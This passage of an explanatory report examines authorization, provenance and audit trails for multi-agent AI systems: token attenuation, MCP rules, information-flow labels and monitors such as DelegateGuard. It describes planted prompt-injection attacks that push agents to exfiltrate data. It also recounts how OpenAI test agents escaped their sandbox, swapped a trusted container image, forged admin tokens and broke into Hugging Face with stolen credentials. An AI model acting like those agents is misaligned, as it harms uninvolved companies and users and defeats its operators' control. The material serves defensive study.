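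Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The storage service keeps a secret key k and issues a token with the signature s₀. Each holder who adds a restriction uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

```
s₀ = HMAC(k,  token identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "bucket = test")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires 15:00")
```

The session gives subagent 17 the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. To remove the expiry time, the subagent would need s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. The storage service recomputes the sequence from k and compares the result with the value it received.

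Only a service that has k can do this, which is a serious limit when an action crosses from one cloud to another. The service must also understand each restriction. A plain macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it gets its remaining authority.

Machine-bound tokens prevent a thief who copies only the token from using it on another computer. Dantuluri and Sundi name two standard ways to make them, mutual TLS and DPoP. In both, the token contains a fingerprint of a cryptographic key, and the caller has to prove that it holds that key. Mutual TLS requires this proof when the connection opens, while DPoP requires a new signature with each request.

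The name is slightly misleading, because the token is bound to a key. An attacker who copies both can use the token anywhere. If 40 subagents on one laptop share a key, the service can't distinguish them, and one could use another's token. More importantly, a hijacked subagent calls from the right machine with the right key, so binding would not have protected the production bucket.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

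Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a new version of MCP with stricter authorization on 28 July 2026. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six changes, which apply established OAuth practice to agents and introduce no new concepts.

The most useful protection ties each token to one server, so a malicious server can't take the token it receives and use it elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject tokens meant for any other. A server that calls another service may not forward the client's token. It must get a separate one from that service's authorization server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

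However, the scheme is optional and covers only servers that clients reach over HTTP. Servers that run as local programs and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials "from the environment". For the release script, that could mean using the same configuration file, with the same ambient authority as before.

Permissions can also grow during a session. If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server refuses the request and lists the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with that scope plus all the scopes it requested earlier, so that the user doesn't have to approve the same things repeatedly. But a session that begins with read access and later needs to delete one file ends up with a token that allows both reading and deleting, and keeps it after the deletion. This weakens least privilege, particularly when all the subagents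 in a long run share one connection. It doesn't break the rule of attenuation, because a fresh authorization enlarges the session's own grant and no subagent gains more than its parent holds.

Dantuluri and Sundi find nothing in these rules that reduces authority as it passes from one agent to the next, or that traces a request back through several agents. Deployed servers also fall well short of the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues' study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

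### When the next step is in another company's cloud

Suppose the database in the release script belongs to a supplier, and subagent 17 asks the supplier's agent to verify the affected records. The developer's employer can issue subagent 17 a narrow token, but the supplier's agent queries the database with the supplier's credentials, under the supplier's rules. The restriction "read these three records" holds only if the supplier's systems can interpret and enforce it.

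*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on rules for a shared environment, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can act unilaterally on all the agents only in the first case. The employer's control over the supplier's agent depends on what the two companies have agreed.

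The standards described above don't close this gap. MCP requires a separate token, which protects the original one from misuse but also means that the original limits don't carry over automatically. Token exchange can represent a chain of actors, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent such chains across the different kinds of token that companies exchange. The supplier may also have no scope that corresponds to the employer's.

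Sweeney (2026) reports in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that the IETF's OAuth group explicitly added agents that act for users to its remit in June 2026, and that several dozen individual proposals now cover some part of agent identity or delegation. Sweeney's own proposal is based on the complaint that no current specification defines how the existing mechanisms fit together.

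Official progress has been modest. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and where gaps remain, without inventing new protocols. Its authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. By September, the IETF group on workload identity (the identity of running programs rather than people) had adopted the text as a basis for its own draft.

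Several individual drafts go further and build attenuation into the token itself. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a client sign a narrower token for another client without contacting the authorization server. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) requires that the service that honours a tool call can confirm that authority shrank at every hand-off, also without contacting an authorization server. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) is designed for chains that cross between organisations. The service checks every link and rejects the whole chain if any link widens the scope or extends the expiry time.

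These would suit the release script because the session could quickly create 40 narrow tokens. But all three are IETF drafts, which anyone can submit, and none is a standard. A valid chain proves only that each step narrowed the authority it received. The supplier still has to trust whoever issued the first token, and both companies have to agree on what each scope means.

### A test of four frameworks, and a broker

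Dantuluri and Sundi examined what developers get by default. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and looked at four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised subagent with more authority than its job requires.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, with MCP's authorization rules. The toolkits prevented none of the four threats by default. MCP offered partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the others. The researchers ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. None of the toolkits claims to be an authorization system. A developer can add the missing checks but may not realise they are missing.

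Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each hand-off, it issues a new, short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the agent that receives it. It checks every tool call without using a model. The broker stopped all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker also presented the victim's machine identity. Dantuluri and Sundi report this as an assumption of the design, since the token's binding to an agent is only as strong as the system that establishes identities.

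In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent that inherited a broad bearer token could perform all 8,100, compared with 1.5 on average when the broker was used.

That contrast follows largely from the set-up. The environment is synthetic, and each action is an abstract pair of a tool and a resource. The broad token reaches everything because Dantuluri and Sundi gave it access to everything, and the figure of 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks they generated. They say the important result is the pattern that reach depends on the task and not on the size of the environment. Any system that enforces attenuation correctly would show the same pattern.

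The experiment doesn't test whether anyone can write such narrow grants for real work. In the simulation, the one or two actions each subtask needed were known in advance, whereas the author of the release script would have to predict them. The test also involved no live model, so it can't show how often useful work would have stalled for lack of permission. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

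### What DelegateGuard stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested language models on five office tasks, such as summarising a confidential contract or reviewing code. They planted malicious instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages from other agents. The instructions told the agent to send data outside, to give a helper more authority than the agent itself had, or to carry on after its permission had ended. The tests included 45 attacks, each with a harmless counterpart.

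Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every one. Larger models may resist better, but DelegateGuard's blocking doesn't depend on the model refusing. This result was expected because each attack required something outside the grant, which is why Tran-Truong and colleagues call their basic test a conformance check.

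In longer conversations, where Qwen could try again after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection. With DelegateGuard it leaked in nine, and the agents still completed all 45 harmless tasks. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

The team also wrote 26 attacks to find the monitor's limits and ran them against five set-ups. Most of the attacks stayed within the permissions the agent already had.

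| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on which data may go where | 3 | 0 |
| Filter that blocks messages containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

On this measure, a simple, fixed list of permitted destinations did as well as DelegateGuard. But DelegateGuard also stopped ten further transfers that the list allowed. In five, an agent tried to send data to its usual destination after someone had cancelled the task. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. A developer who never cancels runs and handles only one kind of data would gain little from using DelegateGuard instead of the list.

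DelegateGuard also depends heavily on the first grant. Adding one external address to that grant "for convenience" allowed 30 of the 45 original attacks to succeed. A missing operation or a wrong label instead caused the monitor to block all the harmless tasks.

### Why a permitted destination can leak

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general result that covers the leaks in code review. It applies to any monitor that allows or blocks actions based on holder, purpose, operation, labels, destination and the chain of grants, but ignores the content and length of messages. If such a monitor permits messages to a destination that an attacker can observe, some sequence of permitted actions will deliver a secret there.

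To prove this, let f(x) be the monitor's decision, where x stands for the holder, purpose, operation, labels, destination and chain. Since the destination is permitted, f(x) = allow for some harmless message m₀. Replace m₀ with a message m₁ that contains the secret, and leave x unchanged. The message is not an input to f, so the monitor still allows it, and the attacker reads the secret.

If subagent 17 could comment on a public bug report, it could post a customer's details there. Adding more conditions to the grant would not help unless one of them depended on the comment's content.

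The step "leave x unchanged" deserves scrutiny because x includes the labels. If a trusted component labeled the details "customer record" and the label stayed on, x would change and the monitor could refuse. In the adversarial tests, the agent declared its own labels, so it could drop them. Reliable labels would partly solve this problem, but they are hard to keep on text that a model has rewritten. To be safe, a system could label everything subagent 17 writes after it has read a customer record, but it would then block the subagent's harmless comments too. Even accurate labels did not help in the code review task, because the agent was allowed to send that kind of data to that destination.

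For the same reason, the monitor can't stop subagent 17 from deleting the wrong files in the test bucket. Attenuation also can't prevent harm that arises when several permitted actions combine. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend adding a content check for destinations that outsiders can see, but their own filter, which stopped every leak, also blocked four of the five legitimate actions.

### Revocation and orphaned subagents

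Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. With orchestration code, stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A developer might close the session that runs the release script while a subagent in another cloud waits in a queue. The subagent is then an orphan, with no running parent but a token that still works.

DelegateGuard handles this by revoking a grant together with every grant that descends from it. The monitor also refuses any action if a grant anywhere above it in the chain is no longer active. A subagent that resumes late can still request the deletion, but the request fails.

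The standard for token exchange has no such rule. An exchange is a one-time event, and cancelling the original token does not by default cancel the tokens that came from it. Jones and colleagues say passing revocations on may be desirable, but leave that to each implementation. A server can issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, so that work can go on after the original credential is no longer valid. The July 2026 version of MCP also explains how clients can request refresh tokens, and Tabata connects this with agents that keep working long after the user has left.

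If a service accepts a token without checking with the authorization server that it is still valid, a revoked subagent can keep using the token until it expires, which might be one minute or several hours later. Short token lifetimes therefore limit the damage. They also require frequent renewal, which gives the authorization server regular chances to refuse but makes every subagent depend on that server. Macaroons and some of the new drafts try to avoid this dependence. If the session itself creates tokens for its subagents, the server has no list of them to cancel.

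Companies can revoke access centrally with an optional MCP extension that connects servers to the employer's login system. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, withdrawing an employee's access there takes effect at once in all clients. This is useful when someone leaves the company, but poorly suited to stopping a single misbehaving subagent, because it also cuts off the developer and the other 39 subagents.

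### Permissions copied at start-up

A subagent may also keep permissions that its user has since lost. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, lets an administrator set which tools each message sender may use. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, when a sender's request starts a subagent, the subagent copies the sender's permissions at that moment and normally keeps the copy even if the administrator later changes the settings.

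Suppose a colleague's message starts a subagent at 10:00 and the administrator removes the colleague's right to delete files at 10:05. The subagent can still delete files at 10:10. Other restrictions, such as those on the whole installation or on subagents in general, apply in their current form, so the administrator can stop the deletion by tightening one of them. OpenClaw also looks up the sender's current permissions when the subagent receives a new outside message.

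A subagent whose permissions are copied from the sender's has the same permissions throughout a job, and it doesn't gain more if the administrator later gives the sender more. The disadvantage is that an administrator who withdraws a permission from the sender may wrongly believe that the subagent has lost it too.

OpenClaw treats other kinds of authority differently. When a subagent requests private memory, the software checks the current state of every parent in the chain, and a subagent whose parent has since been reset gets nothing. Delegation hardly reduces access to credentials. Each agent can have its own, but it can also fall back on the shared ones, and no setting removes that fallback.

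Cancelling a subagent in OpenClaw also cancels everything below it. This matters because subagents can start further subagents, down to five levels by default, with up to five active children each. Those limits would allow 3,905 subagents below one main agent, although other limits may reduce that number. Resetting the conversation also cancels unfinished subagents, and reports a failure if it can't stop them all. Without that warning, the user would have no reason to look for subagents that are still running.

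### Salesloft Drift

The theft of tokens from Salesloft in August 2025 shows what happens when delegated authority lasts until someone revokes it. Salesloft makes Drift, a chat assistant for company websites. Its customers had given Drift OAuth tokens for other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Attackers got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 August, the attackers used them to export records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

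Each customer had authorised Drift to work with its Salesforce records, and the tokens worked whether or not Drift had a task to perform. The attackers therefore did not need to break into Salesforce, and no agent went wrong. The exports appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that the customer had approved.

The attackers would have had much less time if the tokens had expired with each task, and they would have got fewer records if each token had given access to less data. Binding the tokens to a key would have helped only if Drift had kept the key somewhere the attackers couldn't reach. An agent platform that stores tokens for thousands of customers would be exposed in the same way, with the added problem that its subagents may need broad access at unpredictable times.

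Revocation also came too late to contain the theft. The attackers searched the exported records for other credentials, such as cloud access keys that customers had pasted into support requests. Those keys were not derived from Drift's tokens, so revoking the tokens left the keys valid, and each company had to find and replace its own.

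## Provenance: who and what caused an action

After the release script has run, the storage service's log contains the developer's key, a delete operation and the name of the production bucket. To explain the deletion, an investigator also needs the action's provenance, the record of who asked for it and which instructions and data shaped it. For orchestration code, this comes down to three questions:

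1. On whose behalf did the agent act?
2. Which instructions and data shaped the action?
3. Where did the orchestration code come from?

Several people can contribute to an agent's action. Subagent 17 acted for the developer, but a stranger may have written the bug report it read, and someone else may have written the script that directed it. A token that lists a chain of actors only helps establish whom the agent acted for.

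### Two graphs

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The information graph records where content came from and where it can go. For the deleted bucket, they look roughly like this:

```
DELEGATION
employer → developer → Claude Code session → subagent 17 → storage service

INFORMATION
script's author → prompt ────────────┐
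                                     ├→ subagent 17 → delete command
stranger → bug report → code host ───┘
```

The stranger appears only in the information graph. Nobody delegated anything to this person, so checking the delegation chain can't reveal their part in the deletion, even if every hand-off narrowed the authority correctly. The code host belongs in both graphs because it both receives requests and supplies text. Surapani and colleagues trace prompt injection to this double role.

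They would therefore have every tool call pass two tests: whether the agent has the authority to make the call, and whether it may use that authority on the basis of the content that prompted the call. The second test is difficult because the developer asked the subagents to read bug reports, so a path leads from the report to the command even in a harmless run. The test must distinguish a report that supplied a fact, such as a file name, from one that in effect served as an order, but the graph looks the same in both cases.

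### Labels that follow data

Information-flow control is a technique for recording where data came from and limiting where it can go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, links it to work from 1976 and finds that recent defences increasingly apply it to tool calls. Software attaches labels to each piece of data. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, a confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records which sources influenced it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a common scheme in which the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds of data is labelled untrusted.

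*SPA* (2026) applies this rule to plans with several steps. If a step s uses the inputs x₁ to xₙ, its label is

label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

For integrity, ⊔ gives the least trusted of the labels. pc is the label of the control context, which is whatever determined that the step would run.

The rule gives a clear result for the two-step version of the release script, in which one subagent reads the report and another deletes files.

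| Item | What it derives from | Integrity label |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed text in the script | The developer | Trusted |
| Bug report | A member of the public | Untrusted |
| First subagent's answer | Fixed text and bug report | Untrusted |
| Second subagent's prompt | Fixed text and first answer | Untrusted |
| Delete command | Second subagent's prompt | Untrusted |

If deletion requires trusted inputs, the software refuses the command because the report is untrusted. It doesn't have to determine whether the report contains an attack, so clever wording won't help the attacker.

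The control context also accounts for data that determines whether a command runs. Suppose the script deletes all test files whenever a report contains the word "urgent". No text from the report reaches the delete command, but the report's author still decides whether the deletion happens. The rule therefore labels the command as untrusted.

Labels also have to carry over when an agent starts a subagent. A new context window appears to contain nothing confidential, even if the parent has pasted confidential text into the prompt. *APPA* (2026) therefore makes each subagent inherit its parent's labels. The parent's pending approvals don't carry over, so a subagent can't use permission meant for its parent.

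Such strict labels have the same drawback as labels on customer records. They spread to everything subagent 17 writes after reading its report, so the rule would block the deletions the developer wanted.

A more precise system would try to work out what influenced the model. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow a value as the program copies it in memory. A language model may instead paraphrase a sentence, change its plan because of it, or store a note that affects a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tracker for these cases. In tests on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it was substantially better than FIDES, an earlier label-based system, at detecting paths from a source to a sensitive action. A tracker that is usually right is useful to an investigator, but using it to decide whether to allow deletions is riskier, because attackers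 can search for the paths it misses.

### Keeping the plan apart from the content

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. One model plans and has tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, and FIDES both implement this pattern. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, both systems put untrusted tool results into variables, so the planning model can refer to a result without reading it. This keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context window, which limits the spread of labels.

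For one bug report, such a system might work as follows:

1. The planning model reads only the developer's request. It writes a plan to fetch the report, extract the names of leftover files and delete those files from the test bucket.
2. The other model reads the report and returns the names.
3. The software stores the names in a variable, labelled as untrusted.
4. Before each deletion, the software checks the command against a policy, such as one that allows untrusted file names in the test bucket only.

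A report that contains an instruction to delete a production bucket can't add that step to the plan, but it can still affect the file names, so the policy matters. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that CaMeL can also run without policies, in which case it keeps the two models apart but doesn't check how data flows.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents. The extended design keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that a child agent's planning model reads, so only the user's request and other trusted information can determine the plan for the whole system. The two-step release script breaks this rule when it pastes the first subagent's answer into the second one's prompt.

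Untrusted data can still choose between branches that the plan already contains:

```javascript
if (report.severity === 'high') {
  await agent('Delete every file in the test bucket.')
} else {
  await agent('Delete only files older than a week.')
}
```

Here, someone who files a bug report can cause the larger deletion by marking the report as high severity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a violation, because the plan included both branches. The rule in *SPA* would label either deletion as untrusted. This is safer, but it also restricts scripts that legitimately respond to the data they read.

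*Language-Based Agent Control* gives subagents more freedom than the Dual LLM pattern does. Its system, ELBA, lets a subagent call tools but restricts those calls once the subagent has read untrusted data. Subagent 17 could list the test bucket's contents before opening the bug report, but might not be able to delete anything afterwards.

A parent can also limit what a subagent sends back. In *APPA*, the parent fixes the structure of the answer before the subagent reads anything untrusted. The answer still counts as untrusted unless whoever deploys the system explicitly decides otherwise. Claude Code can similarly require a subagent to return data in a set structure. But if the structure requires only a bucket name, the production bucket's name also satisfies it.

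These designs protect a trusted plan from untrusted content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* states that they assume the user, the planning model and the tools are all trustworthy. A workflow script from a stranger's repository doesn't fit that assumption. If the system treated the script as its trusted plan, it would protect the stranger's instructions from outside influence.

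### How Claude Code treats a script's origin

Claude Code's rules show how hard it is to decide whose words a prompt contains. Claude Code marks a prompt that a script passes to a subagent as text the script computed, so in auto mode Anthropic does not let the classifier treat it as a request from the user. The developer typed "Remove leftover test files" into the release script, but the sentence doesn't count as the developer's request when it reaches subagent 17.

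This rule is a sensible default because a computed prompt may combine the developer's words with text from a bug report, and a stranger's script would produce the same kind of prompt. But genuine instructions also carry less weight, so the classifier may block work the developer wanted. The rule also has no effect on calls that never reach the classifier, such as the deletion that the developer's allow rule let through.

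A similar rule applies to "ultracode", the keyword that starts a workflow. In an application built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, the keyword works only if the application marks the prompt as human input. This protection would disappear if the application also marked automatic messages, whether deliberately or by mistake.

When workflows share a name, Claude Code chooses between them by location. A project's version overrides a personal one, and if several folders in the project contain a version, Claude Code runs the one closest to the folder the developer is working in. This helps teams share scripts and adapt them to parts of a large codebase. It also means a repository can replace a script the developer wrote and trusts, and the same command can run different code in another folder. A plugin's workflow can't take over a name this way because its command starts with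 the plugin's name, as in `/acme-tools:release-audit`.

Whether code is trusted also depends on where the agent starts. Under the auto mode rules that Willison quotes, the classifier treats the repository where the agent starts as trusted, but not code that the agent copied from an external repository earlier in the session. A developer who downloads a stranger's repository and opens Claude Code inside it therefore makes that code trusted without reading any of it. The rule has a practical reason, since an agent that distrusted the project it was working on could hardly build or test it.

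Claude Code saves the script of every run to a file, which the user can compare with the script of an earlier run. The file shows which code ran, even if the workflow later changes, but not who wrote the code.

### Signed scripts and tools

A digital signature ties a file to a publisher. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the file has changed. If someone altered a signed workflow, the check would fail, but a user's "don't ask again" choice in Claude Code would still cover the altered file.

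In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked some of the company's own systems, showing the danger of relying on names. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent tampered with a server that stored software for the tests. The agent made the server take a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) from an account the agents controlled and save it under a trusted image's name. A machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A signature check on the receiving machine would have exposed the switch, unless the agent had the publisher's key.

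That condition can fail. In the same series of attacks, agents obtained the key that the server used to sign administrators' tokens and used it to forge a token, which the server accepted.

A signature also doesn't make a workflow safe, since a malicious author can sign a malicious workflow. Scripts that a model writes for a single task are harder to deal with because they have no publisher in the usual sense. Claude Code could in principle sign them, but the signature would only show which session produced a script, not which documents influenced the model as it wrote.

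### Deferring to a brand

Knowing where an answer came from can lead an agent to trust it too much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a subagent's displayed identity affects how much an orchestrating model relies on it. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 dangerous situations, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much.

In each task, the orchestrator could choose among four subagents but could not change any files itself. One subagent had a hidden risky goal, and the other three served the user. The orchestrator saw labels that could show each subagent's model, its tier (top or cheaper) and whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The team sometimes falsified these labels. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

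When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still adopted or carried out the risky answer in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100.0% across the 16 systems. The orchestrator obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The labels had a smaller effect on actions. The risky answer determined the orchestrator's action in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels.

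The 72.0% applies only to runs in which a contradiction arrived, and often none did. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer. In the comparison of labels, the label may not explain the whole difference, because the selection of models also changed in the examples the paper sets out in detail. Another AI model scored the runs, and its agreement with human experts was reasonable but imperfect.

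The team then tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three software environments. The table shows the harm score at the end of a run, where lower is better.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

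Proving that the labels were genuine made the harm score worse in all three environments. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the labels becoming more credible. A genuine label shows which model a subagent uses, but that model may still have read a poisoned document. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores, which also cover matters such as missed warnings. However, it did not reliably reduce final harm, since the harm score rose slightly in two of the three environments.

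This problem mainly affects systems in which a model chooses its helpers as it works, as a parent agent in Warp does. The release script assigns each report in advance, so a subagent can't get extra work by having an impressive label. The same bias could return if a script asked a model to pick the best of several answers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours it had reconstructed the timeline and identified the credentials involved. The company's later reconstruction, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. But at the time of the disclosure,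 Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. It suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well its models could attack software. It had deliberately turned off some safeguards and given the models no direct internet access. Agents got out of the test environment through a flaw in the server that supplied software packages. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, using flaws in the platform together with credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200.

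OpenAI took several days to discover its own role:

| Date | What happened |
| :- | :- |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face again |
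| 20 July | Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that were already cancelled, a detail that Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the actions and OpenAI had records of the agents, but neither company connected the two until they compared their findings. This could have taken longer if OpenAI hadn't contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

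The delegation graph would have misled an investigator at Hugging Face. The agents used other people's credentials, so the chain of authority led back to users who had no part in the attack. The agents also sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, which obscured where it came from.

Provenance was difficult to establish within OpenAI too. Many test runs had used the same credential for the package server until early July, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had made a request. Agents in separate tests also left messages for one another on that server. One agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them there for others to use. OpenAI had not set these agents up as a team, and none had delegated work to another. An investigator who looked for a single agent that caused the intrusion would therefore miss much of the explanation.

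Once the agents' operator was identified, Hugging Face knew whom to contact, but the operator's identity did not by itself show whether the attack was deliberate. OpenAI started the tests and was responsible for containing them, but according to OpenAI (2026), the models went to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

### Identifiers for agents

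Several groups have proposed that agents carry identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares them to the serial numbers that help companies recall faulty products and assign liability. Each identifier would apply to a particular instance of an AI system, so two conversations with the same model could have different ones (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes giving agents identifiers, along with credentials that are limited in scope and lifetime and that the agents can't pass on. Other parties could then check whom they were dealing with, attribute an action afterwards and intervene if something went wrong. Estonia's AI strategy also proposes digital IDs for agents, which CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* describes as the first concrete government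 proposal of this kind.

In the release script, an identifier would let the storage service distinguish subagent 17 from the developer and from the other 39 subagents, as the second name in a delegation token does.

Such identifiers could harm privacy. If an agent used one identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records and learn a great deal about its user. AI Frontiers, a newsletter, published a proposal to store sensitive details with a neutral third party, which would disclose them only through due legal process after an agent had caused harm. This is a reasonable protection for users, but a company under attack needs an answer within hours. The third party's data would also be a valuable target for attackers.

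Agents' identities can also be forged. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical investigator who finds a network log entry in which an agent identifies itself as a version of Claude. Any program can claim that name, so the entry is poor evidence that Anthropic or its model was involved. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes anchoring identities in hardware, which would make them harder to fake in large numbers. However, the release script's 40 subagents share one laptop, so telling them apart would still require trustworthy software.

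Another draft, submitted to the IETF (2026), links records so that each refers to the one before it. If the earlier record can't be found, the recipient must treat the gap as evidence of forgery or omission. This can reveal that someone removed part of a chain, but it can't recover the missing part.

Operators also have little reason to adopt identifiers voluntarily. *How to Count AIs* argues that, other things being equal, people who deploy agents prefer their actions to be hard to trace. Legal pressure to adopt identifiers was still weak in April 2026, when *AI Identity* reported that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

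An intruder has even less reason to carry an identifier. A service could reject every agent without one, but an agent that uses a person's credential looks like that person, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. To detect such agents, the service would have to demand stronger proof of identity from its human users, which would make the privacy problem much larger.

Identifiers are therefore more useful for tracing agents whose operators cooperate. An employer could require them for its own subagents and have its storage service reject calls that lack them. A separate identifier for each test run could also have helped OpenAI work out which of its agents had used the package server, but only after the company suspected its own tests.

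## Auditing: reconstructing what happened across machines

An identifier for subagent 17 helps an investigator only if some system recorded it with the deletion. An audit trail is a set of records that lets a third party reconstruct what an agent did, for whom and under what authority. The third party might be a court, an insurer or a supplier's security team, so the records have to convince someone who has no reason to trust the people who ran the agents.

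Debugging logs, monitoring alerts and provenance records can be mistaken for an audit trail. Programmers use debugging logs to find faults, and may shorten or delete them at any time. Monitoring is meant to catch trouble while work is under way. An alert like AISI's about Tor traffic can stop a test, but it doesn't show what the agents did earlier. Provenance records cover the causes of an action, but an audit trail must also cover the action's result and the permission checks, including refused requests.

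Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls without a credential, because the valid credential makes them look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

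### The record of one tool call

A useful record of the bucket deletion would have at least seven parts.

| Part | For the deleted bucket | What an investigator learns |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Principal chain | Employer, developer, Claude Code session, subagent 17 | Who set the work in motion |
| Authority used | The developer's storage key, which allows deletion in both buckets | Whether the permission was broader than the task |
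| Operation and arguments | Delete; the production bucket's name | What the agent requested |
| Result | Success | Whether the request had any effect |
| Time | Start and finish, and whose clock measured them | The order of events |
| Policy decision | Allowed by the developer's rule for the storage tool | Which check let the request through |
| Parent task | The subtask for issue 17, in this run of the script | Why the agent was working at all |

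The record has to show the permissions in force when the call happened, because the developer might remove the allow rule an hour later. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) also recommends recording the policy version and what the agent had read before it acted. The record should include refused requests too. If a check blocks a command and the agent then looks for another way to get the same result, the refusal is the best clue to what happened next.

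### Four logs of one deletion

In practice, no single log contains all seven parts. An investigator of the release script would probably start with four.

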